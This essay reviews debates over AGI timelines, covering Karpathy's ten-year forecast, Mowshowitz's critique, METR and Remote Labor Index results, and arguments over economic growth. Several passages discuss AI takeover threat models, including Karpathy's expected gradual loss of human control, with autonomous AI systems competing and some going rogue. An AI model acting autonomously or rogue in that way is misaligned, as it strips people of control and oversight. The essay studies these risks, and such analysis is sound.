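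METR's findings then changed their forecasts sharply. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of their original scenario. All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all intellectual work by the end of 2027.

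Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this an overreaction. He argues that METR studied how far AI can automate AI research, and that an AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other fields. That fits Karpathy's view that abilities needn't arrive together. METR had ruled out the growth of final training runs as an explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli suspects that some of it came from computing power used for experiments. If he is right, part of the acceleration came from spending and could fade when spending stops growing so fast.

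Forecasters still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, five years later than Karpathy's date for AGI.

On this evidence, Mowshowitz was right that the years after 2025 would not just repeat the ones before, at least at Anthropic. It is still uncertain how large the speed-up is and whether it extends to work that a computer can't check, so dates from 2027 to the mid-2030s remain possible.

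### Freelance work and the year of the agent

Mowshowitz suggested that 2026 might be the proper "year of the agent" if people get a lot of value from agents on a variety of tasks, not only in programming.

Programming with agents has clearly become widespread. Willison (2026) wrote in September that 2026 was when it "really took off" at OpenAI, as it had for nearly everyone else.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), published in the same month as the Karpathy interview, provides a baseline for other work. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

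Karpathy was therefore right that agents didn't work for this kind of job. They were far from the 90% reliability he counts as the first nine. But the figure dates from before the improvement that changed his mind about coding agents, so it is only a baseline for judging agents in 2026.

Karpathy's own use of agents soon spread beyond code. He told the No Priors podcast that in January 2026 he built one called Dobby to run his house. It found his music system on the home network, worked out how to control it and had music playing after about three requests. It then took over the lights, heating, pool and security camera, replacing six apps. But he wouldn't give it his email or calendar, because he didn't yet trust the technology with them. He also said that working with agents felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once. His experience fits Mowshowitz's idea of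 the year of the agent, since Dobby was valuable for several kinds of task but Karpathy still had good reason to limit its access.

### Karpathy's move to Anthropic

In March 2026 Karpathy told No Priors that researchers at the leading companies were "automating themselves away". He said he felt freer to speak outside those companies, but worried that his judgment would drift if he couldn't see what they were building. Two months later he joined Anthropic. Axios reported that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, and he wrote that the next few years would be "especially formative" for LLMs.

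So Karpathy went to work on the process that Mowshowitz had accused him of leaving out of his forecast. He doesn't appear to have published a new date for AGI since October 2025, and we can't infer one from the job, because someone could have good reasons to take it whether they expected AGI in 2028 or 2035.

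## Why Mowshowitz thinks ten years is alarmingly short

Mowshowitz thinks people should be alarmed even if Karpathy is right and AGI arrives around 2035. He argues that AGI would be among the largest events in history whether it took two years or ten, and that the world would end up in the same place whether it came gradually or overnight. On this view, a longer timeline gives people more time to prepare but doesn't remove the danger.

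Others had reacted to the interview in the same way. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the anti-hype position. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying it was "not at all obvious" that a decade would be enough time to prepare. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy analyst, desperately wanted people to believe both that current AI is "slop" and its marketing nonsense, and that a staggering transformation, possibly including human extinction, was 5 to 20 years away and called for major policy action now. Mowshowitz agreed with the second belief, "with error bars", but called the first only "somewhat true" because he thought the models were already extremely helpful.

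Mowshowitz also compared Karpathy's forecast with Sam Altman's September 2024 forecast that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Ten years is about 3,650 days, so the two dates are close. Altman had treated his date as a reason to hurry, but a year later people took a similar date as a reason to relax.

### The step from gradual to safe

Mowshowitz describes four stories people tell about AGI. An optimist says it will arrive in two to five years, all at once, and change everything. An alarmist warns that it could then kill everyone or take control away from us. A world-weary realist replies that AGI is ten years off and will come gradually, because of physical bottlenecks and slow diffusion through the economy. The realist concludes that growth will hardly change, life will mostly feel normal and nobody needs to worry about extinction. A cynic says AI is just a normal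 technology that automates some tasks.

Mowshowitz has no objection to the realist's forecast, but he says the realist's conclusion "totally, absolutely" doesn't follow from it. In his view, ten years is longer than two or five but still short, and a few more years for diffusion would only delay the same result. He accepts that the cynic could be right if progress stalls soon, but he finds that unlikely and thinks it poor form to treat it as the baseline.

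Mowshowitz is right that how fast AGI arrives and how dangerous it is are separate questions. His claim that a gradual arrival leads to the same outcome is weaker. If early systems fail in visible ways, developers can correct the faults and governments can write rules while mistakes still do little harm. Mowshowitz allows for this when he says that we might use the extra time well, or might not. But gradual change can also make people less careful, because each step looks much like the one before and there is never an obvious moment to object.

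The argument also assumes that the risk from AGI is large and that ten years is too little time to prepare for it, and Mowshowitz defends neither claim in this commentary. Miles's version is easier to defend on the second point because he says only that ten years isn't obviously enough. The realist then has to explain what will be ready by 2035 and why that will be enough. But Miles's version also depends on the risk being real.

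A little over a year of Karpathy's decade has passed. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In November, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks in *AI #196* that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". In the same post, he answered the accusation that Anthropic plans to hand power to superintelligent AI by saying that "The Plan is No Plan". These are opinions about how preparation is going, which nobody has a good way to measure.

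### Karpathy's own forecast of lost control

Karpathy concedes a lot about the danger. He told Patel that superintelligence would be "just automation", but when Patel then asked whether a civilisation full of such AIs would feel different, he said it would be "extremely foreign". He expected people to install AI systems everywhere while fewer and fewer understood them. Society would gradually lose its understanding of what was happening, and then its control. He called this "the most likely outcome".

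Patel objected that control doesn't require much understanding. The president of the United States, for example, has far more power than he has knowledge of what he controls. Karpathy thought this was fair, but still expected people to lose both control and understanding. He imagined many AI systems competing with one another, at first on behalf of people. They would become increasingly autonomous, and some would go rogue while others fought them off. Individual owners might still control their own systems, but society as a whole would no longer get the outcomes it wanted.

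Mowshowitz wrote "No notes, really" about the outcome Karpathy thought most likely. He considered it the baseline scenario, but only if people first solved several other problems that looked impossible to him, so it is one of the better outcomes on his list. It bothered him that Karpathy didn't add an "unless" or say how anyone might prevent it. "Missing mood?" he asked, meaning that Karpathy had stated a frightening belief without the fear that would normally come with it. Karpathy went on to predict steady economic growth and to call himself "very bullish on technology".

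The complaint is a little unfair, because Karpathy returned to the subject later in the interview. He said his "personal big fear" was that AI would leave humanity disempowered, as in the film *WALL-E*, where robots look after people who no longer do anything. This was why he was building a school, Eureka Labs, instead of working at a leading AI company. Mowshowitz shared the fear but doubted that education would help much. Karpathy himself expected well-educated people to stay involved only for a "transitional period", and said that in the long term their role "probably goes away". If so, better education might extend the transition but wouldn't keep people from eventually losing that role.

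Mowshowitz cares about the tone because it affects policy. He complains that Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI at the White House, also called AGI far off and, when pressed, meant something like ten years. Officials have more reason to start work now if they hear "ten years, and then we probably lose control" than if they hear "far off." Karpathy had said he wanted better-calibrated forecasts partly because they have geopolitical consequences.

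### Two percent growth or twenty

Karpathy's calmest prediction was that economic growth would stay at about 2 percent a year, even with AGI. He told Patel that he had looked for the effect of AI in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and couldn't find it. He couldn't find the effects of computers or mobile phones either. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its later features and users arrived so gradually that their effects disappeared into the existing trend. He expected the same to happen with AI.

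Patel thought AGI would be different because it is "labor itself". People have to find uses for a new phone, but a clever immigrant finds work or starts a company without anyone planning it, and billions of AI workers could do the same. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10 percent a year for decades. The Industrial Revolution had raised growth from about 0.2 percent to 2 percent without any single decisive invention. He could imagine AGI raising it to 20 percent.

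An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years and is about 1.22 times as large after ten. At 20 percent a year, it doubles in less than four years and is about 6.2 times as large after ten.

Karpathy replied that computers had also replaced labour without changing the growth rate, and that self-driving cars were now doing the same. He distrusted the records from before the Industrial Revolution. He also thought people were assuming a "God in a box" that suddenly appears and can do everything. But he said he was "pretty willing to be convinced" either way.

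​
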